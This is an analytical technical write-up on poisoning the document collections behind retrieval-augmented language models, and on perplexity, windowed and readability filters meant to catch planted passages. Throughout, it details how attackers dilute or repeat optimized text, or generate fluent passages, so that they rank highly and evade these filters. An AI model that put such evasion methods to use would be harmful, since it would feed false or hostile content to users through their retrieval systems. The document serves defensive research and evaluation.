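Consider a passage of 100 tokens, of which 80 are ordinary text with an average negative log-probability of 3, and the other 20 are an optimized suffix with an average of 8. On its own the suffix has a perplexity of $e^8$, or about 2,980. The whole passage has

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{80\times 3 + 20\times 8}{100}\Big) = e^{4} \approx 55$$

which is far below a threshold of 220. The table shows how the perplexity falls as the attacker puts more ordinary text before the same suffix.

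| Ordinary tokens | Perplexity of the whole passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 |
| 20 | 245 |
| 40 | 106 |
| 80 | 55 |
| 180 | 33 |

Just 22 ordinary tokens, about one sentence, are enough to bring the passage's perplexity below 220. The HotFlip passages and the blockers were easy to detect partly because they had so little ordinary text. The HotFlip passages were entirely gibberish, and the 50 optimized tokens in a blocker follow only a short query.

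The added text can make the passage rank lower, as the fixed slogan did for Zhong and colleagues. But many attackers need readable text anyway to carry their message.

Dilution can also happen by accident. If an operator scores texts after an application has cut them up and joined the pieces, as in the Harry Potter test, the score may average a suffix with fluent text that someone else wrote.

In the *PoisonedRAG* (2024) attack, each malicious text joins a part that gets it retrieved to a part, written by GPT-4, that leads the model to a false answer. When the attack uses the retriever's weights, an optimizer adjusts the retrieval part. The perplexity of the whole text did not separate malicious texts from clean ones, and the paper suggests that the fluent GPT-4 part is one reason. The dilution arithmetic supports this explanation, but it is unclear which reference model produced the result.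 The paper names cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and assigns no probabilities.

Repetition lowers perplexity in a similar way, because a language model can easily predict the second copy of a passage from the first. If it predicted every token of the copy with certainty, the average negative log-probability would halve, and the perplexity would fall to its square root. For the malicious FiQA documents, that would lower the perplexity from 154.1 to 12.4. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports that repeating the malicious content lowered it to 14.4, well below the average for clean documents, and that more repetition lowered it further.

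### Scoring a passage in windows

Defenders usually counter dilution by scoring short stretches of text separately. They compute the log-probability of each token once, with all the preceding text as context, then average the values within windows of, say, ten tokens. The filter rejects the passage if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. In the example above, the suffix fills two windows, each with a perplexity of about 2,980, however much ordinary text comes before it. Repeating the suffix does not help the attacker either, because the first copy still has high perplexity.

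Jain and colleagues tested windows of ten tokens against an optimizer modified to also seek low perplexity. Its prompts passed the plain filter almost every time, but the windowed filter passed only 17% of those with 20-token suffixes and 32% of those with ten-token suffixes. The placement of the windows may partly explain the difference. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one window, while a ten-token suffix usually straddles two. If half of it falls in each and the other tokens are ordinary, each window has an average negative log-probability of 5.5 per token and a perplexity of only 245. Overlapping windows would avoid this with little extra computation, because the token probabilities are already available.

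Windows cause more false alarms because a passage has to pass many tests instead of one. Suppose the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of legitimate windows exceed it. A passage with $m$ windows then has at least one above the threshold with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^m$$

if the windows are independent. That is 9.6% for ten windows and 39% for fifty, so longer documents suffer most. In practice the rates are lower, because unusual windows tend to occur together, as in a page of code. Short windows also vary more. If tokens varied independently, averages over ten tokens would spread about three times as widely as averages over 100. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity naturally, and one long web address can fill a window of ten tokens.

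The defender can correct for this by recording the highest window score in each legitimate reference passage and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The false-positive rate then returns to about 1% for passages of the same length, but the higher threshold lets milder suffixes through. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, compared with 6.3% for the plain filter, though it flagged fewer on two of the five models.

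*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of fixed windows and takes each token's context into account.

### RAGuard's two chunk scores

Cheng and colleagues use just two windows. RAGuard splits each text into two chunks, either near the middle or at a punctuation mark, and computes the average negative log-probability $f$ of each. From these it derives two scores, the perplexity difference and the perplexity maximum:

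$$\text{PD} = f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}), \qquad \text{PM} = \max\big(f(\text{first}),\, f(\text{second})\big)$$

The scores rely on clean text being about equally predictable throughout, unlike text that combines a fluent part with an optimized part. The table shows the scores for 100-token passages split in the middle, using the values from the dilution example.

| Passage | First half | Second half | PD | PM |
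|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 20-token suffix at the end | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Gibberish throughout | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 odd tokens in the middle | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The difference in perplexity between the two halves reveals the suffix at the end, even though the half containing it has a perplexity of only 148. When the whole text is gibberish, there is no difference between the halves, so the filter needs the maximum to catch it. Both scores largely miss twenty unusual tokens in the exact middle, though ten-token windows would find them.

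RAGuard rejects a text if its difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the 1,000 sampled texts, or if its maximum is in the highest 2.5%. Cheng and colleagues describe 2.5% as the limit on false alarms, but the difference rule alone rejects 5% of texts like those in the sample, and the two rules together reject between 5% and 7.5%. The complete system also rejects texts that are unusually similar to the query.

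RAGuard screens texts when a user asks a question. It retrieves 15 texts instead of the usual five, filters them, and passes up to five of the rest to the language model. A false alarm therefore excludes a text from one answer but leaves it in the collection, and another retrieved text can usually replace it.

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on the PoisonedRAG attack with GPT-2 as the reference model. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned texts the filter missed, then the percentage of clean texts it wrongly rejected.

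| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 40.7 / 69.7 | 41.6 / 39.6 | 58.7 / 70.4 |
| Windowed perplexity | 29.2 / 20.4 | 28.5 / 19.7 | 27.4 / 19.3 |
| RAGuard's chunk scores alone | 10.7 / 4.3 | 35.0 / 2.5 | 29.5 / 4.6 |
| Complete RAGuard | 3.8 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 3.9 | 5.9 / 9.9 |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the whole-text filter did worse than chance, rejecting a larger share of the clean texts than of the poisoned ones. Filtering by chunk scores produced far fewer false positives than either of the other filters and missed far fewer poisoned texts on Natural Questions. On the other two datasets, it still missed about a third of the poisoned texts, slightly more than the windowed filter did. Much of the complete system's advantage on those two datasets comes from the similarity rule, which does not use perplexity.

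The false-positive figures need to be read with caution. On HotpotQA, the whole-text filter rejected 21.7% of clean texts when there was no attack and 70.4% during this one. A fixed threshold gives the same result for a clean text regardless of what else is in the database, so either the threshold or the set of clean texts must have changed. RAGuard's figures have a similar problem. A version using only the difference and similarity rules rejected 40.0% of clean texts on Natural Questions. The complete system adds a third rule, so on the same texts it should reject at least as many, but its figure is 2.8%.

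All these scores depend on some part of the passage being improbable. Splitting the passage into windows therefore helps little if the attacker generates fluent text throughout. When Zhang and colleagues set a Llama-2 perplexity filter to catch 80% of such passages, it also rejected 13% to 17% of legitimate passages.

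## How generated text can be fluent and still rank

Some of the fluent strings counted earlier also rank highly, because encoders are designed to match texts by meaning, even when the wording differs.

Training has to bring many differently worded questions and answers close together, so the encoder maps many fluent texts to nearly the same vector. These include correct answers, wrong answers, partial answers and other questions on the same subject. Similarity does not measure whether a text is true or who wrote it.

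Fluent passages can rank because training has already moved the embeddings of text on a topic towards those of queries on that topic. If the embeddings of fluent passages were instead spread evenly over all directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size, the chance that a given passage had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with a given query would be less than one in $10^{270}$. Even $10^{39}$ fluent strings would then almost certainly include none that close.

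An attacker can also give up some similarity and still rank. To enter the top ten, a passage only has to outscore the tenth-best genuine passage, whose score is usually far below the highest an optimizer can reach. Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example from the retriever E5, for a query about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. Their gibberish passage had a similarity of 0.976. The best genuine passage, which gives the name as Topper, had 0.905, and the next two had 0.889. A fluent passage at 0.90 replacing the gibberish would have come second.

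The better an attacker knows the query, the higher they can get ordinary text to rank without an optimizer. In their single-query tests, Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a toxic message followed by a plain copy of the query. It reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on which of the nine retrievers they used. On three more recent encoders, the figures were 47%, 80% and 100%.

A copied query is much less effective against a whole topic, because it matches only one phrasing. With ten passages made from copied queries, the attack on E5 reached the top ten for 5% of unseen Harry Potter queries and 1% of unseen mortgage queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif then had a language model summarize the top-ranked genuine passages for the sample queries, and appended the summaries to the hostile message. This raised the rates to 18% and 2%, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. Fluent text on the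 topic is therefore closer to the target queries than unrelated text is, but a search is needed to cover most of the remaining distance.

### Semantic collisions

The idea of running such a search under a fluency constraint predates corpus poisoning. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) defined a semantic collision as a text that a model scores as similar to a given input although the two are unrelated in meaning. This reverses the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to an input preserves its meaning but changes the model's output.

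To keep the generated text unrelated to the query, Song and colleagues removed the query's content words from the vocabulary before each search, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the query. For a query about cannabis oil, for example, the search could not use the obvious words. An attacker doesn't have to follow this rule, so these experiments probably understate how well fluent text can rank.

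Their first method ignored fluency. It treated each position in the text as a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusted the blends by following the gradient, and then converted them into actual words. The results were gibberish with higher similarity scores than HotFlip achieved. To get past a perplexity filter, Song and colleagues changed what the search maximizes:

$$(1-\beta)\,S(q,c) + \beta\,\log P(c)$$

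Here $S(q,c)$ is the similarity of the candidate text $c$ to the query $q$, $P(c)$ is the probability of $c$ under a language model, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much fluency counts.

Two of Song and colleagues' experiments involve retrieval. One used Birch, a news search system that fetches 1,000 articles by shared words and then re-ranks them with a BERT model that reads the query together with each sentence. For each of 50 topics, they took irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000 and inserted a collision into each. Birch is not a dense retriever, but the other experiment used something closer to one, a dialogue system that compares embeddings to pick one of 20 candidate replies.

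| Method | Articles moved into the top 10 | Articles moved into the top 100 | Collisions ranked first among 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 16.5% | 78.5% |
| Search without a fluency constraint | 49.9% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| Fluent search | 12.3% | 60.6% | 86.0% |

Making the text fluent lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points in the dialogue test, but removed three quarters of the top-10 successes in the news test. Song and colleagues suggest that the news topics were harder because they were short phrases with a narrow meaning. The ban on related words may also have reduced success more in the news test, since fewer other words suggest a narrow topic.

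In the dialogue test, the fluent collisions scored higher on average than the correct replies, 22.15 against 17.14, but did not make much sense. For a speaker who had trained as a vet and disliked it, the search produced "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier but should". Such text can still have low perplexity because each word is a plausible continuation of the last few.

Song and colleagues also measured how much genuine text a GPT-2 perplexity filter rejected when it was set to catch 90% of each kind of collision. For unconstrained collisions, it rejected 0.8% of the news text and 5.2% of the replies. Those figures rose to 13.7% and 93.8% for fluent collisions. A third kind repeated common words such as "of", which lowered its perplexity because a language model soon assigns the repeated words a high probability. It read even worse than the fluent kind, but it moved more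 articles into the top ten (20.6%), and the filter rejected 29.3% of the news text to catch it.

### Putting a price on improbable words

Later attacks build fluency into the search in four broad ways. One keeps the combined score of Song and colleagues, so an improbable word must raise similarity more than a probable one to be chosen.

In the earlier basketball example, the passage so far reads "The player retired in", and the candidates for the next word are "June", "Chicago" and "rookie". The invented probabilities and similarity gains are the same as before. With a weight of 0.2, "Chicago" scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 = 0.48 − 0.92 = −0.44.

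| Word | Probability | Gain in similarity | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.05 | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −1.50 |
| Chicago | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.44 | −2.00 |
| rookie | 0.000002 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.77 | −1.42 | −5.81 |

"Rookie" wins for weights below about 0.10, "Chicago" wins from there to about 0.27, and "June" wins above that. "Chicago" is the word a writer trying to raise the passage's score would have picked. At higher weights, the search produces ordinary text that does not raise the score.

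The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the similarity scores. If the retriever used cosine similarity and all the gains were a hundred times smaller, a weight of 0.05 would be enough to select "June". The useful range also changes from one position to the next, so a single weight will be too strict at some positions and too lax at others.

This approach also requires the encoder and the language model to divide text into the same tokens, because it computes one gradient for both parts of the score. The two models often divide text differently, so Ben-Tov and Sharif trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch with BERT's tokenizer.

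### Limiting the choice of words

A second approach uses the language model only to shortlist words and then chooses among them by similarity, so the attacker has no weight to tune. In the example, if the shortlist leaves out every word with a probability below 0.001, "rookie" is excluded and "Chicago" is chosen.

If every token must have a probability of at least $p$, the passage's perplexity cannot exceed $1/p$, so a minimum of 0.01 guarantees a perplexity of 100 or less. A cut-off by rank gives no such guarantee. The most probable 1% of a 30,000-token vocabulary is 300 tokens, and where the next token is nearly certain, even the tenth on that list may have a very low probability.

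### Writing from left to right

Both approaches can work by replacing tokens in an existing text, as HotFlip does, but each replacement has to fit the words after it as well as those before it. When a language model instead writes from left to right, each new word only has to fit the words already there, and the model can build a natural sentence around an unusual word.

The search keeps several drafts at once. At each step, the language model generates a few continuations of every draft, the encoder scores each extended draft for similarity to the target queries, and the search keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate ten continuations for each of 50 drafts, up to a length of 32 tokens. The encoder therefore scores about 16,000 partial texts, out of the $10^{32}$ sequences possible with ten choices at each of 32 steps.

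This version selects drafts by similarity alone, and the text stays probable because GPT-2 supplies the candidates. A second version by Zhang and colleagues adds a score for naturalness, their term for readability, by using another language model to judge whether the draft makes sense.

A left-to-right search can also use the combined score, as Song and colleagues did for their fluent collisions. Scoring every word in the vocabulary at each step would have required running their target model once per word, so they used the gradient to shift the language model's predictions towards words that raise similarity, then scored only the top few exactly.

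One drawback is that the search scores drafts before they are complete. A draft whose best words would have come later may score poorly at the tenth token, and the search then discards it permanently. Keeping more drafts reduces this problem but requires proportionally more computation.

### Rewriting a fluent text

An attacker can also start with a fluent passage on the right topic that already carries the message, change a few words or have a language model rephrase a sentence, and keep each version that ranks better and still reads well. The message stays intact throughout the search, whereas passages that a generator writes only for similarity often have no message. One that Zhang and colleagues obtained for "spotify" says little more than that Spotify is a place, a culture and a kind of music.

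The drawback is that the search stays close to its starting point. Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted word replacements, as described earlier, and so had very few successes. Rephrasing whole sentences widens the search but may change the attacker's intended meaning.

### Ranking for a trigger word

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fluent and gibberish passages. They chose ten trigger words, including "spotify", "BMW" and "olympics", and made one passage for each, using Contriever as the encoder. For the target queries, they put the trigger word in front of ordinary MS MARCO queries on any subject. They used 128 of these queries in the search and 100 others in the test. These queries are artificial, because most people who mention Spotify in a search are asking about Spotify. Real queries on a topic may lie closer together or further apart than these do.

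The table gives the average top-k rates over the ten words. "Drafts" is the number of candidate texts that the search keeps at each step. COLD, published in 2022, is a general method for generating text under constraints. It adjusts a blend of words at every position, then converts the blends into text. Zhang and colleagues had to modify it because the original produced nothing useful when the goal was similarity to an embedding. For the plain prose, they asked GPT-4o for a sentence that used the trigger word six times.

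| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose repeating the word | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| COLD | 11% | 22% | 43% |
| HotFlip, 10 drafts | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| Low perplexity only, 10 drafts | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| Low perplexity only, 50 drafts | 53% | 73% | 90% |
| Readability score added, 10 drafts | 31% | 57% | 84% |
| Readability score added, 50 drafts | 37% | 64% | 88% |

The headline result is that low-perplexity passages reached the top ten more often than gibberish, 73% to 69%. But the 73% comes from a search that kept five times as many drafts. With ten drafts each, HotFlip leads by 69% to 63%. (Equal numbers of drafts do not mean equal computing, because the two searches do different work at each step.)

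Neither lead is secure, because there were only ten trigger words and the results varied widely between them. With 50 drafts, the low-perplexity method beat HotFlip on "spotify" by 81% to 43% but lost on "xbox" by 65% to 86%. It was ahead on six of the ten words. Its average lead was about five percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, and leaving out "spotify" reduces that lead to one point.

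Adding the readability score had a more consistent effect, lowering the top-10 rate for all ten words, by one point for "xbox" and 20 for "olympics". However, Zhang and colleagues also switched from GPT-2 to the larger Llama-3.1-8B for proposing words, which may explain part of the drop. They do not report rank results for Llama without the readability score.

The loss also depends on how high the passage must rank. In the top 100, the fluent methods did about as well as HotFlip. For first place, the readability score lowered success by 16 points even with 50 drafts. An attacker who needs only one of several places in a language model's prompt therefore loses less by writing readable text than one who needs the top search result.

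Plain, on-topic prose written by a language model ranked poorly, even though it repeated the trigger word. For "lebron james", it never reached the top ten, while text from the low-perplexity search did so for 97% of queries. Ranking therefore depends mostly on which fluent text is chosen. As with gibberish, the gains apply mainly to the encoder under attack.

### Ranking for every query

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test of Zhong and colleagues, in which the attacker wants a passage returned for any query. They sorted 50,000 queries into 500 clusters, made one passage per cluster and tested the passages on 1,000 other queries. Passages made with HotFlip reached the top ten for 1% of these queries, compared with 25% for the low-perplexity method and 8% for the method with the readability score.

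Zhang and colleagues' HotFlip result is hard to reconcile with the original. They reported a top-20 rate of 1% with 500 passages, while Zhong and colleagues had reported 99.4% on the same encoder with only 50.

The newer experiment used shorter passages (32 tokens instead of 50) and a larger collection (MS MARCO instead of Natural Questions), which would have made it harder. The similarity measure probably matters more. Zhong and colleagues used the dot product, which gives longer vectors an advantage. Zhang and colleagues optimized cosine similarity and treated all embeddings as having length 1, which removes that advantage.

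The reruns by Ben-Tov and Sharif fit this explanation. When they applied the method of Zhong and colleagues to MS MARCO with 100 passages, its top-10 rate ranged from 0% to 2.1% on the five retrievers that use cosine similarity, so 1% would be an ordinary result. The comparison is inexact because their passages also had to carry a fixed toxic message.

Still, the baseline was weak, and a good part of what looks like a limit of gibberish passages comes from HotFlip. On four of those five retrievers, GASLITE did about three to nine times as well as the older method, and on the fifth it reached 3.4% where the older method had reached 0%. On Contriever with the dot product, GASLITE reached 93.6%, while the rerun of the older method reached 4.4%.

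A result that favors fluent text by 25 to 1 is also suspect for a more general reason. Fluent passages are a subset of all passages, so the most similar passage overall is at least as similar to the target as the most similar fluent one. If a search restricted to fluent text does better, the unrestricted search has missed passages it could have chosen. (Fluent passages might carry over better to queries the attacker has not seen, but with about 100 queries in each cluster, that could hardly account for so large a gap.) The same applies to the news test of Song and colleagues, where HotFlip moved no articles into the top ten and the fluent search moved 12.3%. Comparisons with HotFlip show that fluent passages can rank, but they are a poor measure of how much requiring fluency weakens an attack.

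### The same optimizer with and without fluency

Adding a fluency constraint to a strong optimizer, while changing as little else as possible, gives a better measure. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this with GASLITE, attacking E5 with ten passages per topic. One variant added GPT-2's perplexity to the score and restricted tokens to the 1% most probable under GPT-2. Another used only the restriction. The third kept the original score but shortened the optimized suffix from 100 tokens to ten.

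They then applied a perplexity filter. The filter worked well against ordinary GASLITE passages, but all three variants kept most of their success. In separate tests, the attack's success declined moderately as they gradually raised the weight on fluency. They chose a weight intended to bring the passages close to the average perplexity of legitimate ones.

The filter was lenient, since its threshold was the highest perplexity among the legitimate passages. The first variant would probably pass a stricter filter too, because its perplexities are in the same range as ordinary text. In the variant with a ten-token suffix, the readable message before the suffix dilutes its effect on the passage's perplexity. Scoring short windows of text might expose the suffix, but Ben-Tov and Sharif tested only whole passages.

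The low-perplexity text still reads strangely. The suffix for one Harry Potter passage ends with "He has just been learning how to fly and fly people." The grammar and topic are both nearly right, which is enough for GPT-2 to assign the text low perplexity and for E5 to rank it highly.

### Whether low perplexity and success exclude each other

Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of attack that had suggested adversarial text could not be both fluent and effective. Morris, Lifland and colleagues found in 2020 that attacks on several language tasks lost over 70% of their success when the altered texts had to be grammatical and keep their original meaning. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that the optimizers they tested could not produce jailbreak prompts that both had low perplexity and worked.

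Fluency conflicts with the attacker's goal more in classifier attacks and jailbreaks than in retrieval. An attack on a classifier starts with an existing text, such as a favourable film review, and tries to make the classifier label it unfavourable. If the altered review must still be favourable, the attacker has to keep the sentiment that a good classifier responds to. A jailbreak has to overcome training meant to make the model refuse, and that training covers fluent requests best.

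An attacker who poisons a collection has no original text to preserve. The retriever's training also helps the attacker, because it was meant to produce high scores for fluent text on the query's topic, which is what the attacker wants to write. Requiring fluency rules out most of the strings that an optimizer could use, but it still allows text that resembles relevant passages.

The jailbreak result also concerned only what certain optimizers could find, not whether such text exists. People had already written jailbreaks in normal prose, such as those that Alon and Kamfonas tested. Ben-Tov and Sharif point to later work in which optimized jailbreaks also get past perplexity filters.

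In retrieval, the conflict returns when the target queries have no common subject. A fluent passage is usually about something, and its embedding leans towards that subject and away from the others. This may be why the readability score cost so much in the test on all queries, where it cut the top-10 rate from 25% to 8%, compared with a drop from 73% to 64% for trigger words. (The readable passages in the test on all queries came from a search with only ten drafts, so some of the loss may be due to that.)

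### Whether retrievers favour low perplexity

Fluency might even help a passage to rank. Several studies have found that retrievers built on pretrained language models score documents written by a language model above human-written documents with the same content, a tendency called source bias. Documents from language models tend to have low perplexity, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *PERPLEXITY-TRAP* that source bias arises because the retrievers have learned to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance.

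In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues varied perplexity while trying to keep the meaning fixed. They had Llama-2-7B-chat rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less probable words. They measured perplexity by hiding words and having BERT predict them. Higher temperatures gave higher perplexity, and relevance scores fell as perplexity rose. For the retriever ANCE, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship.

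Rewriting can alter the content slightly, and content affects both perplexity and relevance. A research paper, for example, is harder to predict than casual conversation and suits different queries. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this influence with an instrumental variable, a quantity that shifts the supposed cause but has no other route to the outcome. Their instrument is the source of the document, human or machine. They use it first to predict perplexity, and then use the predicted perplexity to explain the relevance score. With an instrument that has only two values, the two steps amount to a ratio:

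$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{average score, machine} - \text{average score, human}}{\text{average perplexity, machine} - \text{average perplexity, human}}$$

If the machine-written versions scored 0.3 higher and had a perplexity 2 lower, the estimated effect would be −0.15 per unit of perplexity.

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect for six retrievers on each of three datasets. Of the 18 estimates, 16 are negative, and 10 of those are statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither positive estimate is significant. The evidence is strongest on a general web-search dataset, where five of the six retrievers show a significant effect, and weakest on a collection of scientific articles, where only one does.

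The coefficients range from −28.15 to 2.42, but the retrievers use different score scales, so a larger coefficient need not mean a larger effect on rank. For TAS-B, a dense retriever, the estimates on the three datasets were −0.96, −0.48 and −0.39. For Contriever, they were −0.02, −0.05 and −0.02, and only the −0.05 estimate was significant. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak but point out that a small difference in score can change the order of two otherwise equal documents.

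The ratio measures the effect of perplexity only under the strong assumption that a document's source affects its score in no other way. A language model that rewrites a document may also make it clearer, shorten it or use words closer to those of the query, but the method attributes the whole difference in score to perplexity. The temperature experiment partly addresses this objection because a language model wrote all the versions it compares, but a higher temperature also changes which words appear.

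Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Developers usually build retrievers by taking a model trained to predict hidden words and training it further to match queries with documents. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues prove that the gradients of the two tasks point in the same direction, so a change to a document's embedding that makes its words easier to predict also raises its similarity to the query. The proof assumes that the query and document embeddings already point the same way, so it applies to relevant documents, not to arbitrary text.

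Their proposed remedy is to estimate perplexity's effect on each retriever's scores from 128 examples and subtract it from every document's score. On a scale where negative numbers mean a preference for machine-written documents, this moved Contriever from −62.3 to −31.3 on a set of biomedical queries, removing about half of the preference. On the web-search dataset, it moved ANCE from −21.0 to 35.0, a stronger preference for human-written documents. These results suggest that a single perplexity coefficient per retriever captures the bias only roughly.

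The finding suggests that an attacker's low-perplexity passage may get a small advantage over an equally relevant one written by a person. Improbable text can still rank well, and GASLITE's gibberish outranks genuine passages on every retriever in its single-query tests. The experiments don't rule this out because they compare ordinary documents with rewritten versions of them, whereas an optimizer searches for rare exceptions. The effect is also too uncertain on Contriever to explain the results for trigger words.

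Correcting the bias this way could make gibberish more dangerous. The estimated effect of perplexity on a document's score is usually negative, so subtracting it raises the score in proportion to the document's perplexity. A HotFlip passage would therefore gain far more than any ordinary text. An operator would have to remove the high-perplexity passages before applying the correction.

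## Why low perplexity is not the same as readable

A text is readable if it makes sense to a person. A text with low perplexity is predictable, but it is not necessarily readable or true. The invented examples below differ in all three properties.

| Text | Predictable | Readable | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Magic Flute* premiered in Vienna in 1791. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Magic Flute* premiered in Vienna in 1891. | Yes | Yes | No |
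| Mozart, Zauberflöte, K. 620, Wien 30.IX.1791 | No | To a music librarian | Yes |
| The Magic Flute is the Flute of the Magic Flute in the Flute. | Fairly | No | It makes no clear claim |

In ordinary writing, predictable wording and sense usually come together, because people with something to say tend to put familiar words in a familiar order. A perplexity filter relies on that link. An optimizer has no reason to preserve it, since predictable wording is enough to pass the filter. (The wrong date for the premiere would pass any test of wording.)

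In 2024, Zhang and colleagues generated a low-perplexity passage for the trigger word "xbox" that includes the question "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". Most of the words are plausible after the ones just before them, but together they make no sense. Giving GPT-2 the whole passage does little to expose this, because perplexity only measures how well each word follows from the text so far. If that text is a jumble of short phrases about Xbox, another such phrase is a likely continuation.

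### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Repeated text is the clearest case of text that is predictable without making sense. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and recorded the probability that the model LLaMA-7B gave to "A" after "Answer is". With repetition, that probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested 11 models on 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and books, and 1,000 made of random words. Repeating the sentences ten times greatly raised their probability on every model. Even the random sentences, which started near zero, came close to 1.

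The repeated text can be as short as two tokens. In another test, Yan and colleagues kept two neighboring tokens and replaced all the others at random in each repetition. After several repetitions, the probability of the second token following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated the two, the probability rose to about 0.2.

Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. An article about Xbox keeps using the word "Xbox", so a model that has learned to predict such articles assigns the word a higher probability once it has appeared.

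Repeating a trigger word therefore helps the search in two ways. Each mention can bring the passage closer to the target queries, and it also makes the next mention more probable. If repetition raises the probability of six tokens in a 32-token passage from 0.001 to 0.4 each, the passage's perplexity falls by about two thirds.

A larger reference model is unlikely to solve this problem, because the effect grew with model size in tests by Yan and colleagues. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition raises a sentence's probability most when the sentence is already probable. Random sentences gained less in its tests than in the later tests by Yan and colleagues, who think this may be because the earlier model was smaller and had less training data. The same tendency makes models repeat themselves when they generate text, which *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes happens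 across many model sizes and architectures.

This effect is what let the attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* get past a GPT-2 perplexity filter by repeating the malicious text.

### Checking for duplicates and low values

A defender can delete repeated sentences before computing perplexity, so that copying no longer lowers the score, or reject passages with many repeats. *Learning to Break the Loop* measured sentence-level repetition of only 0.01% in human-written text, so the check should rarely affect ordinary prose. Song lyrics, forms and pages with repeated menus would need more care.

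This check catches copied sentences but misses the Xbox passage, which repeats no three-word sequence. Only the name repeats, making up seven of the 27 words if "Xboxes" counts. A filter could instead measure how often the most frequent content word appears, but genuine pages about a brand also repeat its name. Zhang and colleagues print the five passages that a system retrieved for a question about eBay, including a planted one that they had optimized for readability as well as rank. The word "eBay" makes up about one word in six of the planted passage and about one in seven of two genuine ones. Five passages are too few to establish typical rates, but any threshold between those two figures would wrongly reject many shopping pages.

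The defender can also set a lower limit on perplexity and reject text that is unusually easy to predict. *ADMIT* (2025), which describes an attack on fact-checking systems, gives some support for this. Its test mixed 100 malicious passages with 900 clean ones, and it reports an AUC of 0.23 for a filter that rejects high perplexity. The malicious passage therefore had the lower perplexity in about 77% of pairs of one malicious and one clean passage, and a filter that rejected low values instead would have an AUC of 0.77. As with *PoisonedRAG*, the paper names a tokenizer but not the reference model.

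A lower limit on perplexity also rejects some legitimate text, such as standard legal wording and famous passages that the reference model saw many times in training. A defender who rejects 1% of legitimate passages at each end of the range loses 2% in total. An attacker can aim for the middle of the range, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did when they chose a fluency weight to match the average perplexity of legitimate passages.

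### Asking a language model whether a text makes sense

A readability filter prompts a chat model to assess whether a passage makes sense, then turns the answer into a score. The assessment covers the whole passage, so a passage can score poorly even when each word is probable. In one test, Zhang and colleagues built ten passages from words proposed by Llama-3.1-8B, choosing among the proposals by similarity. The filter rejected all ten, even though the same model was one of its two judges.

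Zhang and colleagues published three versions of their work between October 2024 and March 2026, and the evidence for the filter changed with each one. In the October 2024 version, which calls it a naturalness filter, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered yes or no to whether a passage was meaningless, whether it was unintelligible and whether it was gibberish. Each "no" added one point, for a total score from 0 to 6, and the filter rejected passages that scored below a chosen minimum.

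The table shows the share of texts rejected at each minimum. The columns for planted passages cover passages made for trigger words and passages made to rank for any query. "Readable" means the search also used a readability score.

| Minimum score | Real documents | Trigger words, low perplexity only | Trigger words, readable | Any query, low perplexity only | Any query, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
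| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 100% | 0% | 74% | 7% |
| 4 | 6% | 100% | 20% | 87% | 32% |
| 5 | 9% | 100% | 40% | 95% | 57% |
| 6 | 16% | 100% | 70% | 97% | 72% |

Every low-perplexity passage for a trigger word scored zero, meaning both models gave the unfavorable answer to all three questions. The filter could therefore reject all of them without rejecting any real documents. But this result comes from only ten passages, so the filter's true detection rate could be well below 100%.

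Without false positives, the filter caught only 60% of the 500 passages made to rank for any query. These passages have no trigger word to repeat, which may be why more of them made sense to the judges.

Adding the readability score made the passages much harder to catch. To reject 70% of the passages made for trigger words, the filter also had to reject 16% of real documents. Zhang and colleagues had used only one of the three questions during the search, with only Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The passages also did well on the other two questions and with GPT-4o as the judge, so a defender cannot rely on keeping the judge secret.

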